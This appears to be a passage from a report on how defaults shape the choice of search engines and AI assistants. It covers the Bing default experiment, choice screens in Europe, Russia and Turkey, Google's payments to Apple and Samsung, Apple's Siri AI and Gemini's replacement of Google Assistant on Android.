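Very few Google users switched to Bing when they were made to choose a search engine. Active choice removes both effort and inattention, so neither was keeping many of them from Bing. More people chose Bing after being paid to try it, and these extra people must have underestimated it or grown used to it. The changed-default group differed from the paid-trial group mainly in that nobody asked its members to choose again. A month after the start, Bing had 40% of searches in the changed-default group and 22% in the paid-trial group, counting people who had refused the money. Allcott and colleagues attribute most of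 that difference to inattention. They estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their default and that the effort of changing it is equivalent to less than one cent per two weeks of use.

The "effort" in the simple model therefore describes search poorly. Having to click through the settings deters hardly anyone. People stay with the default because they have not thought about switching, have never tried the alternative, or like what they have.

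Allcott and colleagues used their estimates to simulate the American market for search on computers and see how much each cause matters. The last column gives the average gain or loss to users in dollars a year.

| Simulated change | Google's share | Effect per user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
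| Bing as the default, then a choice screen after two weeks | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| No effort, inattention or mistaken beliefs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |

Google would keep about three-quarters of the market even if everyone paid attention and knew how good Bing was. It would still lose more than a third of the market if Bing became the default. Many of the people it lost would be worse off, because they strongly prefer Google but would never get around to changing back.

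Quality had less influence than one might expect. For some people in the paid trial, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, putting the worst first. They rated Bing lower, but its share after the trial was only 3.4 points lower. With a sample of this size, that difference could be due to chance, but the true effect could also be as large as nine points. Before trying Bing, Google users had expected its results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

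The experiment also casts some doubt on comparisons between devices, such as the European Commission's between Android and Windows phones. Allcott and colleagues estimate a similarly large gap between browsers, with Google's share at 99% on Chrome and 22% on Edge, where Bing is the default. But when they made Bing users choose a search engine, only 14% moved to Google. Two-thirds of the Bing users said they used it partly for Microsoft's reward points. Such gaps can arise because different people use different products, but the evidence for this is thin because the final sample had only 65 Bing users.

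All the participants used computers, and changing a default may be harder on a phone. They also answered surveys for money and were younger and better educated than the average American. Three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had consulted for Google in litigation.

A more important difference from AI assistants is that the participants rarely used two search engines. Only 6.6% made more than a tenth of their searches on an engine other than their default, whereas most of the American AI users in Zou's survey had used both ChatGPT and Gemini within a month. The experiment measured the power of a default where people seldom added a second product, and in the simple model, a default is strongest in that case.

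### Choice screens in Europe, Russia and Turkey

A *choice screen* makes the user pick a default from a list. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, studied choice screens on Android phones in Europe and Russia, and a different intervention in Turkey. They compared the change in Google's share of mobile searches in each place with the change over the same period in countries where regulators had not intervened.

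The shares in the table are averages for the 18 months before and after each intervention, from the 2023 version of the study. The estimated effects come from the published version. The European Economic Area (EEA) consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, but the EEA data here also include Britain.

| Place | What changed | Google before | Google after | Estimated loss for Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
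| EEA | Choice screen on new Android phones from March 2020 | 98.5% | 98.2% | less than 1 point |
| Russia | Choice screen on new and existing Android phones from 2017 | 67.1% | 58.0% | more than 10 points |
| Turkey | Phone makers became free to choose another default | 96.8% | 86.5% | more than 10 points |

The Russian estimate is the least settled of the three. In the earlier version, it was about 7 points, with results from 7.6 to 12.2 for different comparison countries and periods.

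One reason for the small effect in Europe is that few people saw the screen. It appeared only when someone set up a new Android phone, and Decarolis and colleagues calculate that after a year and a half it had reached about a third of the Android phones in use. But they also estimate that about 95% of the people who saw it picked Google, which had previously handled 98.7% of mobile searches. Showing the screen to every Android owner would therefore have lowered Google's share among them by only about three or four percentage points. The calculation depends on assumptions about how fast people replace their phones, but no plausible assumption would reduce the share picking Google from 95% to half.

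Rival search engines blamed the design of the choice screen for its small effect on market share. At first, Google auctioned three places on the screen in each country, and the winners paid Google each time a user picked them. Ecosia, a search engine that funds tree planting, told Search Engine Land that winning an auction only added to its costs (*Google's search choice screen had virtually no effect on search market share*). The auction also sometimes kept Google's largest local competitor off the screen. In September 2021, Google made participation free and expanded the list to as many as twelve engines, with the five most popular at the top. Decarolis and colleagues found that Google's largest competitors then appeared more often, but Google's share did not fall in response. The auction was a bad way to choose the list, but it probably wasn't why people stayed with Google.

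Russians already knew a strong alternative to Google. Fortune reported in August 2017 that Yandex, a Russian company, had about half of all searches in Russia, slightly more than Google, but only 32.6% of searches on phones, where Google had about two-thirds. Many Russians presumably used Yandex on their computers and Google on their phones because Google was the phones' default. The choice screen offered them Yandex on their phones too, including phones they already owned. Within about 18 months, Yandex's share had risen by roughly as much as Google's had fallen.

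Familiarity also mattered in the three interventions. Decarolis and colleagues found that a search engine gained more on phones in countries where more people already used it on computers, with Bing as the main exception. This agrees with the American experiment, in which people hardly ever chose Bing until they had tried it.

In Turkey, which had no choice screen, the competition authority made Google remove contract terms that required phone makers to set Google as the default search engine. In May 2020 Yandex announced that it had become the default in Huawei's browser and in the search bar on the home screen of Huawei phones, so people using those phones did not have to seek it out or choose it from a list. Yandex's share of mobile searches in Turkey averaged 2.8% before the intervention and 12.2% after it.

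The Turkish result fits the experiment, in which changing the default moved far more people than asking them to choose. But some of the ten points probably reflect changes in what the two companies offered, because Google withdrew its shopping comparison from Turkey at about the same time and Yandex was adding services there.

Choice screens may also have a larger effect in markets other than search. Takshashila Institution's *Browser Choice vs Defaults* (2026) describes evidence from the EU that many phone owners do not keep the preinstalled browser when shown a choice screen. This may be because Europeans know more browsers than search engines.

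### What Google paid to be the default

Google has spent heavily to remain the default. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024) that Google had illegally monopolized search. He found that the company's distribution deals "foreclose a substantial portion of the general search services market", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults* (2024).

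Under these deals, browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers made Google the only preloaded default in exchange for a share of the advertising revenue from searches made through their products. Google paid them more than $26 billion in total in 2021, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Google LLC*. Apple received $20 billion in 2022 for the default in its Safari browser, and its share of Safari's search advertising revenue was 36%, as PhoneArena reported in *Federal judge rules that Google runs a monopoly with its search*. Bing's entire revenue that year was $12 billion, according to JD Supra.

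According to iClarified's *Judge Rules Google Illegally Monopolized Search Market* (2024), the court put Google's share of American searches at 89.2% overall and 94.9% on mobile devices. Bing had 5.5% overall and 1.3% on mobile devices. Google argued that its payments for default placement also funded better browsers and phones. The law firm Steptoe notes that the court found little evidence that Apple had spent the money on Safari, but accepted that Mozilla had probably spent its payments on Firefox. In 2025 the court banned exclusive deals but let Google keep paying to be the default.

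These sums could mean that defaults are very powerful, because no company would spend $26 billion a year on a position that made no difference. Google has long said instead that people use it because it is better, and that competitors are one click away. People's choices support Google's account, since 95% of Europeans picked Google from a list and 99% of Americans in the experiment kept it, but they also make the payments look puzzling.

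What Apple would do without the payment mostly explains why Google pays. Google gives Apple 36% of the revenue from Safari searches. If Apple made Bing the default, Google would pay nothing and keep all the revenue from people who switched back to Google. Paying is therefore worthwhile if Google would otherwise lose more than 36% of those searches. In a simulation by Allcott and colleagues, Google would lose 45% of its Chrome users if Bing became the default in Chrome. If Apple instead showed a choice screen, the European and American results suggest that Google would lose a few percent, and 36% of the revenue would be far too much to pay.

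This calculation is rough because it applies results from computers to a browser used largely on phones. Google may also have had other reasons to pay, such as discouraging Apple from building a search engine. But the calculation shows that the payments are consistent with most people preferring Google. The payments protect Google against a rival becoming the default. If that happened, many people who prefer Google would not switch back, and others would find that they liked the rival well enough.

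Chen and Schwartz, in *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*, show that the company with the better product usually wins when companies bid for a default. Users may still be worse off, because the winner can show them more advertisements or collect more of their data before they switch to a competitor. They also find that choice screens help users at first but can deprive the weaker company of the users it needs to improve.

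Google's quality may be partly a result of its defaults, because people's searches and clicks help a search engine rank its results. Using Bing's records, Allcott and colleagues estimate that if Bing had Google's data, the share of searches in which people click its top result would rise modestly, from 23.5% to 24.8%. The estimate depends on strong assumptions and leaves out other improvements that revenue from a larger audience could fund. In *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, Hovenkamp (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that a dominant company's defaults discourage weaker companies from investing when they cover much of the market, but that a narrow default held by a smaller company, such as Bing's in Edge, can have the opposite effect.

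Most people who use Google seem to prefer it, but many have only a weak preference, which they formed without trying another search engine. Defaults affect these people most, because the default determines which search engine they get to know.

Bhargava, Kramer and Wipusinawan (2025) expect companies to use preset defaults for chatbots as they have for search engines, and Google has already paid Samsung to preinstall Gemini. A buyer who relies on ChatGPT needs only an easy way to keep using it, much like a Russian who already used Yandex at home. Someone who has never used an AI assistant is more like the Google users who had never tried Bing, and may never find out whether another assistant would suit them better than the default.

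## Apple: Siri AI on the iPhone

Siri has been the iPhone's default assistant since 2011. It came with the phone, opened at the press of a button and could call a contact or set an alarm without the owner opening an app. Yet more than a billion people came to use ChatGPT, which had none of these advantages. In 2026 Apple rebuilt Siri around modern AI models and kept it as the default, so the iPhone is now a test of how much being the default helps an assistant once the assistant itself improves.

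### How much people used the old Siri

In July 2026 the investor Gene Munster asked people on X how often they used Siri. Of the 1,750 who voted, 17% chose "daily", 7% "weekly", 37% "rarely" and 39% "never", according to MacDailyNews' *Daily usage of Siri among iPhone owners is currently 17%* (2026). Munster concluded from the replies that people trust Siri only with a few commands whose failure matters little to them.

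The poll is weak evidence about iPhone owners. Anyone on X could vote, including people with Android phones, who would choose "never". Those who saw the question were probably more interested in technology than most people, so more likely to have ChatGPT already. People also forget small requests, such as asking for a timer while cooking. With 1,750 votes, chance would shift the 17% by only about two points either way, but a large sample doesn't correct for who chose to answer. A better survey would question a random sample of iPhone owners, as Accent did in Britain about switching phones.

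Siri receives more than 2.5 billion requests a day, according to AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion daily Siri requests put Apple's AI overhaul in perspective* (2026), which takes the figure from Apple's November earnings discussion. Apple also has more than 2.5 billion devices in active use, according to Herrera's *Apple’s new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over* (2026), so the average is about one request per device per day. That average is consistent with people using Siri on only 17% of devices. Each of those devices would then produce about six requests a day, which is plausible for somebody who uses Siri for timers, calls and music.

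The device argument depends on assistants being about equally good. The old Siri could not write a cover letter or explain a tax form, as ChatGPT could. Siri's record therefore does not refute the argument, but it does show that a button and system-level access could not make up for a gap that large.

### ChatGPT inside Siri

Apple's first remedy, from December 2024, was to let Siri pass requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT when Apple's own technology could not handle them. PBS's *Elon Musk sues Apple and OpenAI alleging they are stifling AI competition* describes this as using ChatGPT as an "answer engine".

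OpenAI expected ChatGPT's link with Siri to bring better recognition, more registered users and more paying subscribers, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri* (2026), a Ukrainian account of OpenAI's court filings. OpenAI also asked to be the only outside assistant in Siri for two years, but Apple refused. By January 2025 OpenAI thought the start had been slow and cut its forecast of additional weekly users. Mendes (2026), in *OpenAI says Apple Intelligence users showed little interest in ChatGPT integration*, reports that OpenAI later wrote that the link had "dramatically underperformed". 9to5Mac, relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that OpenAI had thought the link could bring in billions of dollars a year in subscriptions, but that it came nowhere close.

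OpenAI had a reason to stress the failure in court. Elon Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in 2025, claiming that their deal shut out competitors such as Grok. xAI argued that an ordinary chatbot app lacks the "functionality, usability, and integration" that ChatGPT has in Siri, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025). That argument is weaker if few people used ChatGPT through Siri. The key usage figures in the filings are blacked out, according to Homola's *Propadák jako alibi?* (2026). But OpenAI cut its forecast months before xAI sued, so it probably did not invent its disappointment for the court.

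Use was low partly because owners had to turn the link on. MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026) describes an opt-in process of several steps. Only recent iPhones had the link, and Siri still received every request first. OpenAI said that Apple's AI software as a whole also saw little use, a description that gives TechRadar's *‘Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage’* its title. OpenAI blamed Apple, and an unnamed executive told Bloomberg that Apple had not "even made an honest effort".

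ChatGPT was therefore never the iPhone's default, and its poor results in Siri are weak evidence of what would happen if the side button opened it. To use it through Siri, people had to start with an assistant many of them had stopped trying, while the ChatGPT app was one tap away. The episode suggests that having a product built into a phone's software does little for an outside company when the phone maker controls how people reach the product.

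Relations between Apple and OpenAI then broke down. In May 2026, OpenAI was considering legal action over ChatGPT's integration with Siri, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly mulls taking Apple to court over ChatGPT’s Siri integration* (2026). In July, Apple sued OpenAI over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Zimmermann's *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets* (2026).

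### How Siri AI works

Apple released Siri AI, the new version of Siri, to the public with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026, but still labels it a beta, or test version. Owners can start it by saying "Hey Siri", pressing the side button or swiping down from the top of the screen. A Siri app also keeps past conversations, much like ChatGPT's. Apple (2026) limits Siri AI to the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 16 and later models, and offered it first in English. It is not available in China or on iPhones in the EU.

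Siri AI runs on several models of different sizes, which Apple describes in a research post. The smallest runs on the phone and has 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The most capable recent iPhones run a 20-billion-parameter model instead. A model that large would not normally fit in a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps it in storage and loads only the parts that suit the request, using between 1 and 4 billion parameters at a time.

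Harder requests go to Apple's system of servers, called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says the system doesn't store users' personal data or give Apple access to it, and outside researchers can check this claim. One server model handles most of this work. A larger one, for complex reasoning and tasks with several steps, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers.

Google also helped make the models. In January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology", according to their joint statement (Google, 2026). Apple's executives later described a more limited role for Google. In MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, says that Apple uses none of the models that Google supplies to its own customers. Apple's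 head of AI, Amar Subramanya, says that the company trained its models on its own data and refined them with answers from Google's best Gemini models, a technique called *distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate a stronger one. An iPhone owner who asks Siri a question is therefore using an Apple model trained partly on Gemini's answers, not the Gemini assistant.

The companies did not publish a price. Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year, a twentieth of the $20 billion that Google paid Apple in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari. The difference fits the view that a good model is now easier to obtain than access to a billion phone owners, although the two payments buy different things and search advertising is a far more proven business than AI assistants.

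Two other parts of the system give Siri its personal context and its ability to act. One is an index of the owner's messages, emails, photos and other content, which is part of Spotlight, the iPhone's built-in search. The index is *semantic*, which means it can match a request to content with a similar meaning even when the words differ. It stays on the phone. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* says that building it can take several days after an upgrade.

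The other is App Intents, a framework developers use to tell iOS what their apps can do. A notes app might offer the action "add text to a note" and specify that the action requires a note and the text to add. Siri can then carry out the action without the owner opening the app.

Suppose someone holds the side button and says, "Text Sam the confirmation number for our hotel in Lisbon." Apple's description of the system implies roughly these steps:

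1. Siri turns the speech into text. A program called the system orchestrator works out that the request needs a piece of personal content and an action in an app.
2. Siri searches the Spotlight index on the phone and finds the hotel's email.
3. The orchestrator chooses a model according to how hard the request is and how much personal context it needs. A model on the phone may be able to pick the number out of one email. If the owner had changed the booking three times, the orchestrator might use a server model to sort out which number is current.
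4. Siri looks through the available app actions, selects the one for sending a text and fills in Sam's name and the number.
5. The Messages app sends the text, normally after the owner has approved it.

If the owner then asks about this weekend's weather in Lisbon, Siri uses Apple's World Knowledge Service to get current information from the web.

The process fails if the confirmation number is only in a travel company's app and the developer has not added the app's content to Spotlight. That was a common problem at first. Viticci (2026) tested Siri AI for a month before its release and, in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, gave its lack of support for other companies' apps as one reason for not relying on it.

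### What other assistants can do on an iPhone

Given the same request, ChatGPT could find the confirmation number if the owner had connected it to their email account, but it could at most draft the text message for the owner to send. An iPhone app can ask for permission to see photos, contacts and the calendar, but iOS offers no permission to read Messages or search the Spotlight index. The table compares Siri AI with an independent assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

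| Task on an iPhone | Siri AI | Independent assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Open with the side button | Yes | Not in most countries |
| Find something in Messages | Yes | Only if the owner pastes it in or adds a screenshot |
| Find something in email | Yes, in Apple's Mail app | Yes, once the owner connects the account |
| Answer questions about the screen | Yes | Only if the owner adds a screenshot |
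| Act in other apps | Yes, where developers offer actions | Mostly through online accounts that the owner connects |
| Do long research or work tasks | Poorly | Well |

Some of these obstacles are small. On recent iPhones, an owner can set the Action button, a separate key above the volume controls, to open ChatGPT. Many people also keep their mail, calendar and files with Google or Microsoft, and an independent assistant can read these with the owner's permission. So the context that only the phone has is mainly text messages, the content of the screen and whatever apps store on the device. For a family that arranges everything in iMessage, however, this context may be most of what an assistant needs to know.

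The Siri app also includes ChatGPT, but not prominently. In a June test version, users pressed and held the text field, tapped "Ask…" and picked ChatGPT from a menu whose only other entry was Siri, according to Mendes (2026) in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*. Mendes calls this quick, but opening the ChatGPT app takes a single tap. People who prefer ChatGPT therefore have little reason to go through Siri, and people who have never used ChatGPT are unlikely to find the menu.

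### Whether a good-enough Siri is enough

In Stratechery's *The iPhone’s Last Stand* (June 2026), Ben Thompson describes a demonstration in which an Apple executive asked Siri for a reminder to enter a lottery for concert tickets. He points out that the best AI agents could have entered the lottery themselves, but he gives several reasons why having a weaker assistant may not hurt Apple much.

Thompson argues that most people want recipes, repair tips and the occasional picture from an assistant, and an ordinary chatbot can provide them. Companies pay for software that saves time, but consumers rarely do. Dropbox, the file-storage service, spread quickly among consumers but took years to learn that businesses were the customers who would pay. Siri can find something in a message or email and act across apps, which no other assistant on the phone can do to the same extent. He concludes that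 "Siri being good enough is enough", at least for now.

This is a weaker claim than the device argument. Thompson expects iPhone owners to use other companies' AI through apps and Siri when they need something personal. Apple needs people to keep buying iPhones, and they would do so even if every owner took difficult questions to ChatGPT. Siri could therefore succeed for Apple without becoming anyone's main assistant.

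Thompson's reasons also conflict with each other. If most people do not want an assistant to do things for them, Siri's ability to act across apps is worth less too. Its ability to find things is still useful, but people probably need that less often than they need an answer.

Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, takes a position similar to Thompson's. He said in October that Siri's main advantage is not intelligence, according to *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT* in Tom's Guide.

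The early reviews broadly agree that Siri AI is good enough for simple requests. In July, Viticci called it a much better Siri, said it would probably be a "massive success" and saw it as a serious threat to OpenAI among people who use ChatGPT for free. His longer September review, *iOS and iPadOS 27* (Viticci, 2026), credits Siri AI with three advantages that no competitor can match: its place in the device, its knowledge of the owner and its access to apps. But he found its models worse than the competition's and could not see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions. In November, Herrera described the reviews as mixed and wrote that Siri AI was well behind the leading chatbots.

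Apple's published tests compare its new models with its old ones, so they do not show how far behind Apple is. Human graders preferred the main server model's answer on 64.7% of prompts and its predecessor's on 8.7%, a large improvement from a low starting point. Subramanya rated Apple's largest model as similar in quality to Google's best, while Viticci thinks Apple's models are far behind the leading ones. Both could be right, because smaller models handle most requests and people judge Siri by whichever model answers them.

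Cost may also hold Siri AI back. Apple told investors in November that running it would reduce profit margins and that AI features that need a server would have usage limits. TechCabal's *All Apple Intelligence features you should expect in iOS 27* says the limits apply daily and are higher for people who pay for iCloud+, Apple's storage subscription. OpenAI also limits free use of ChatGPT, but a default assistant loses much of its convenience if it stops working partway through a task, and the people who use assistants most will be the ones who reach the limit.

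### Whether apps will stay at the center

M.G. Siegler, who writes the newsletter Spyglass, describes a longer-term danger to Apple. OpenAI, Meta and others want people to order food, book taxis and pay bills through their assistants. If that happens, people might no longer need apps, and the App Store would lose its hold on them. Siegler (2026) argues in *Apple Leveraging Apps for AI • ChatGPT vs. Google Search* that Apple's answer is a developer preview it announced that autumn.

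Until then, Siri AI could use only content and actions that fitted categories Apple had defined. The preview lets any app offer its own actions, such as checking a delivery, booking a table or placing an order. Developers can also teach Siri "skills", which combine several actions into one. Siegler argues that all of this depends on apps people have already installed. An owner with a restaurant-booking app could ask Siri for a table without connecting any accounts, because they in effect gave permission when they downloaded the app. Siegler also thinks that people trust Apple far more than they trust OpenAI or Meta.

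If this works, the loop that once sustained the iPhone, in which apps attracted users and users attracted developers, could start again with actions that Siri can carry out. A developer with an iPhone app has already done most of the work, so joining takes less upfront work than it did for Windows Phone. But a company can also offer its service to ChatGPT. If most companies do, the actions will no longer distinguish one assistant from another, just as having Instagram no longer distinguishes an iPhone from an Android phone.

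Some developers may prefer not to work with Siri. A shopping app earns money by showing customers advertisements and extra products, which it can't do when Siri places the order without the customer seeing the app. Google once weakened Windows Phone by withholding YouTube, and a large retailer could weaken Siri the same way. Small companies that need customers have more reason to cooperate.

There is little evidence yet of how this will turn out. Siegler himself calls the preview mostly a notice to developers, with the public release to follow in 2027, and recalls that Apple has long promised more from Siri than it has delivered. In early November, Apple was still testing deeper links between Siri and Apple's own apps. Ternus told analysts that Siri is "primarily request-based today", meaning it answers when asked and does not work through long tasks on its own.

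Competing agents have not become popular either. Siegler cites a report that almost nobody uses an AI agent to book an Uber. This supports Thompson's view of what consumers want, at least for now, and gives Apple time. Munster, however, considers personalized agents the biggest risk to Apple's ecosystem, and complained after the November earnings call that Apple did not want to talk about them.

### What happened to ChatGPT after the release

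ChatGPT grew from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in 60 days, according to a report Siegler quotes from the newsletter Big Technology, which interviewed OpenAI's Adam Fry. The report appeared around the start of November, so most of those days fell after Siri AI's release. If large numbers of iPhone owners had been abandoning ChatGPT for Siri AI, its user numbers might not have risen so fast.

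ChatGPT's growth rules out a sudden mass departure, but it could easily hide a smaller one. Siri AI was missing from iPhones in the EU and China, and it needed a fairly new phone. If 200 million people had it by early November, half of them also used ChatGPT, and one in ten of those gave up ChatGPT entirely, ChatGPT would have lost 10 million users. It would then have grown by 200 million users instead of 210 million, and nobody could tell the difference from the total.

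A count of weekly users also doesn't show whether people who still use ChatGPT have moved most of their questions to Siri. We would expect that shift if Siri AI mainly takes over quick questions, as Viticci predicted. Seven weeks is also a short time to change a habit, especially for people who gave up on Siri years ago and may not know Apple has replaced it.

Apple's figure of 2.5 billion requests a day does not help much. xAI's lawsuit used a 2024 estimate of 1.5 billion a day, according to *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration*, so use of Siri seems to have grown by about two-thirds in two years. But Apple's figure does not separate Siri AI from the old Siri, which still runs on hundreds of millions of older devices, and it counts a request for a timer the same as a request for a travel plan.

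The limits on Siri AI's release would allow a much better test. The iPhone 15 Pro has Siri AI, but the ordinary iPhone 15, released the same day in 2023, does not. A researcher with app-usage data could compare how each group's use of ChatGPT changed after September 14. Measuring the change matters because Pro owners may always have used ChatGPT more. If Americans with the Pro model began to open ChatGPT less often and those with the ordinary model did not, Siri AI would be the likely cause. German owners of the Pro, who do not have Siri AI, would be a further check.

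## Google: Gemini on Android phones

Apple rebuilt Siri under the same name, whereas Google retired Google Assistant and made Android's assistant button open Gemini, which people could already install as an ordinary app. Gemini runs on some of the world's best models, so Android is a fairer test than the old Siri was of whether the device decides which assistant people use. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in 2026, but at the end of 2025 its users opened it much less often than ChatGPT's users opened ChatGPT.

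### How Gemini replaced Google Assistant

Google launched Assistant in 2016 and the Gemini app in 2024. In *The Assistant experience on mobile is upgrading to Gemini* (Marquardt, 2025), Google announced that Gemini would replace Assistant on most phones by the end of 2025. That December, Google postponed completing the switch until 2026 (9to5Google, *Gemini will replace Google Assistant on Android in 2026*). By January 2026, Gemini was already the default on phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, OnePlus and Motorola, according to heise online's *Google Assistant*, but owners could still switch back to Assistant in the settings.

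The option to switch back to Assistant lasted until September. Google emailed owners to say that it would start removing Assistant on September 4 and that nobody could switch back afterwards, as Li (2026) reported in *Google Assistant shutting down on Android and Wear OS in September*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Assistant Shutting Down On Mobile Devices On September 4* (2026) reprints the email. Saying "Hey Google" or holding down the power button would open Gemini, on the phone and on any watch, headphones or Android Auto car display connected to it. Cars with Google's software built in kept Assistant, and Google had separate plans for televisions and speakers. By the end of September, Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, found that the option had gone from a Samsung, a Poco and a vivo phone.

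Gemini requires only Android 10 and 2 GB of memory, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini, your new personal AI assistant*. Phones with Android Go, the edition for cheap hardware, could not run it at first, but Android Authority reported that Google began giving them a lighter version, Gemini Go, in June 2026. Google also carried over some of each owner's history from Assistant. In most countries, Gemini uses a person's past Assistant calls and messages to work out which contact they mean by a name such as Sam. People who switch assistants on their own usually have to leave such history behind.

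Some users disliked the change. Sharma (2026), in *Users say 'Gemini as the Google Assistant is a disaster'*, collected complaints from Reddit that Gemini failed to find contacts, set alarms unreliably and explained at length why it could not do things that Assistant used to do. One user now asked a partner with an iPhone to set the cooking timer. Reddit threads attract dissatisfied people, so they can't show how common such failures are, but Google had warned in its own guide that simple requests might take longer with Gemini. For some Android owners, Gemini could handle harder requests than the old Siri but failed at simple ones that Siri could manage, such as setting a timer.

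Google's control over the button makes an assistant look a lot like part of the operating system. People who had bought a phone with one assistant received another through an update, whether they wanted it or not. Voss explains in *The OS That Brought Its Own AI* that on most phones they can disable Gemini but not uninstall it. But Android lets owners assign the button to another company's assistant, which iPhone owners in most countries cannot do.

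### What Google pays Samsung

Google develops Android, but Samsung decides what comes preinstalled on Galaxy phones, and Google pays Samsung to include Gemini. Peter Fitzgerald, who manages Google's partnerships with device makers, described the arrangement in April 2025 in testimony before Judge Mehta in the search monopoly case. According to Nylen, in *Google paid Samsung ‘enormous sums’ for Gemini AI app installs*, the payments began in January 2025 under a contract that runs for at least two years. Samsung receives a fixed monthly payment for each device that comes with Gemini, plus a percentage of what Google earns from Gemini subscriptions and advertisements, though Gemini had no advertisements at the time.

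The court did not disclose the amount, which a government lawyer called enormous. For comparison, under an earlier deal Google paid $8 billion between 2020 and 2023, or about $2 billion a year, to make Google Search, the Play Store and Google Assistant the defaults on Samsung's mobile devices.

Fitzgerald acknowledged that Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had also made offers to Samsung to put their AI apps on its phones. With a better offer, OpenAI might have had ChatGPT preinstalled on millions of Galaxy phones without making a phone itself. Samsung took Google's money to include Gemini even though it has its own assistant, Bixby. This counts against the device argument, which depends on phone makers promoting their own assistants.

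The contract lets Samsung add other assistants, and Samsung has done so. Its *Galaxy AI Expands Multi-Agent Ecosystem To Give Users More Choice and Flexibility* (2026) announced that the assistant from Perplexity, a company best known for AI-written answers to web searches, would work on the Galaxy S26. Owners could open it with a spoken phrase or the side button, and it could act inside Samsung's notes, clock, gallery, reminder and calendar apps. Samsung justified the addition with its own research, which found that nearly eight in ten users relied on more than two types of AI agent, but it gave no details of how it had asked them.

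Perplexity therefore has system-level access on these phones, but it is not the default. According to Samsung's instructions from June 2026, owners have to download the app, log in and select it as their assistant (Samsung, 2026), which few may bother to do. Sensor Tower put Perplexity's worldwide share at no more than 5% in May, according to InternetUA's *Частка ChatGPT на ринку ШІ вперше опустилася нижче 50%* (2026). That figure covers all phones, so it does not show how many S26 owners chose Perplexity, but nothing in it suggests that the deal made Perplexity a major competitor.

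### How often people used Gemini

Cohen and colleagues compared seven phone apps: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Grok. Their Sensor Tower data run from May 2023 to December 2025 and cover downloads, daily and monthly users, and consumer spending through the app stores, worldwide and on iPhones and Android phones. The data exclude business contracts and use on the web.

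In December 2025, 87.4% of Gemini's users were on Android. Gemini's *stickiness*, its daily users divided by its monthly users, was 17%, compared with 43.5% for ChatGPT. In a 30-day month, the average Gemini user therefore opened the app on about five days and the average ChatGPT user on about 13.

Dividing daily users by stickiness also gives an estimate of monthly users. Gemini had about 60 million daily users. If those were 17% of its monthly users, it had roughly 350 million monthly users (60 ÷ 0.17). ChatGPT's 390 million daily users, divided by 0.435, imply about 900 million monthly users.

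| December 2025, phone apps | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 390 million | 60 million | 2.5 million |
| Stickiness | 43.5% | 17% | 19.5% |
| Implied monthly users | 900 million | 350 million | 13 million |
| Yearly app revenue per daily user | about $9 | about $0.60 | about $28 |

Gemini had about 39% as many monthly users as ChatGPT but only about 15% as many daily users. If Gemini's monthly users had opened it as often as ChatGPT's users opened ChatGPT, it would have had about 150 million daily users instead of 60 million.

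Cohen and colleagues conclude that Google's distribution gets people to install Gemini but had not yet led them to use it regularly. That is plausible, but apps that people have to seek out can also have low stickiness, and Claude's was only slightly higher than Gemini's. Cohen and colleagues attribute Claude's figure to people using it for particular professional tasks, and its high revenue per user supports this explanation. Stickiness alone can't show whether people use an app for specialist work or opened it by accident. ChatGPT may have been the only assistant that many people had made a daily habit.

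Google reported more than 750 million monthly Gemini users for the last quarter of 2025, over twice the number implied by the phone data. Google's count includes web use, which probably explains much of the difference, and may also include some of the built-in use that app trackers miss.

People have since begun to use Gemini more often. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said in July that the app had 950 million monthly users and that its daily users had tripled in a year. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports 400 million monthly users in spring 2025, so the monthly figure rose at most 2.4 times. Stickiness, the ratio of daily to monthly users, therefore increased by at least a quarter. An increase from 17% to 21%, for example, would still leave Gemini at about half of ChatGPT's level in December 2025.

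Pichai pointed to new features, such as a daily briefing and a personal agent called Gemini Spark. The switch from Assistant may have contributed too. Someone who asked Assistant for the weather every morning could become a daily Gemini user without changing their routine, if Google counts such requests.

### What made Gemini grow

*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's count of monthly Gemini app users rose from 650 million in the third quarter of 2025 to more than a billion a year later. During that time Google made Gemini the default on more Android phones but also released better products, so the timing alone doesn't show which contributed more to the growth.

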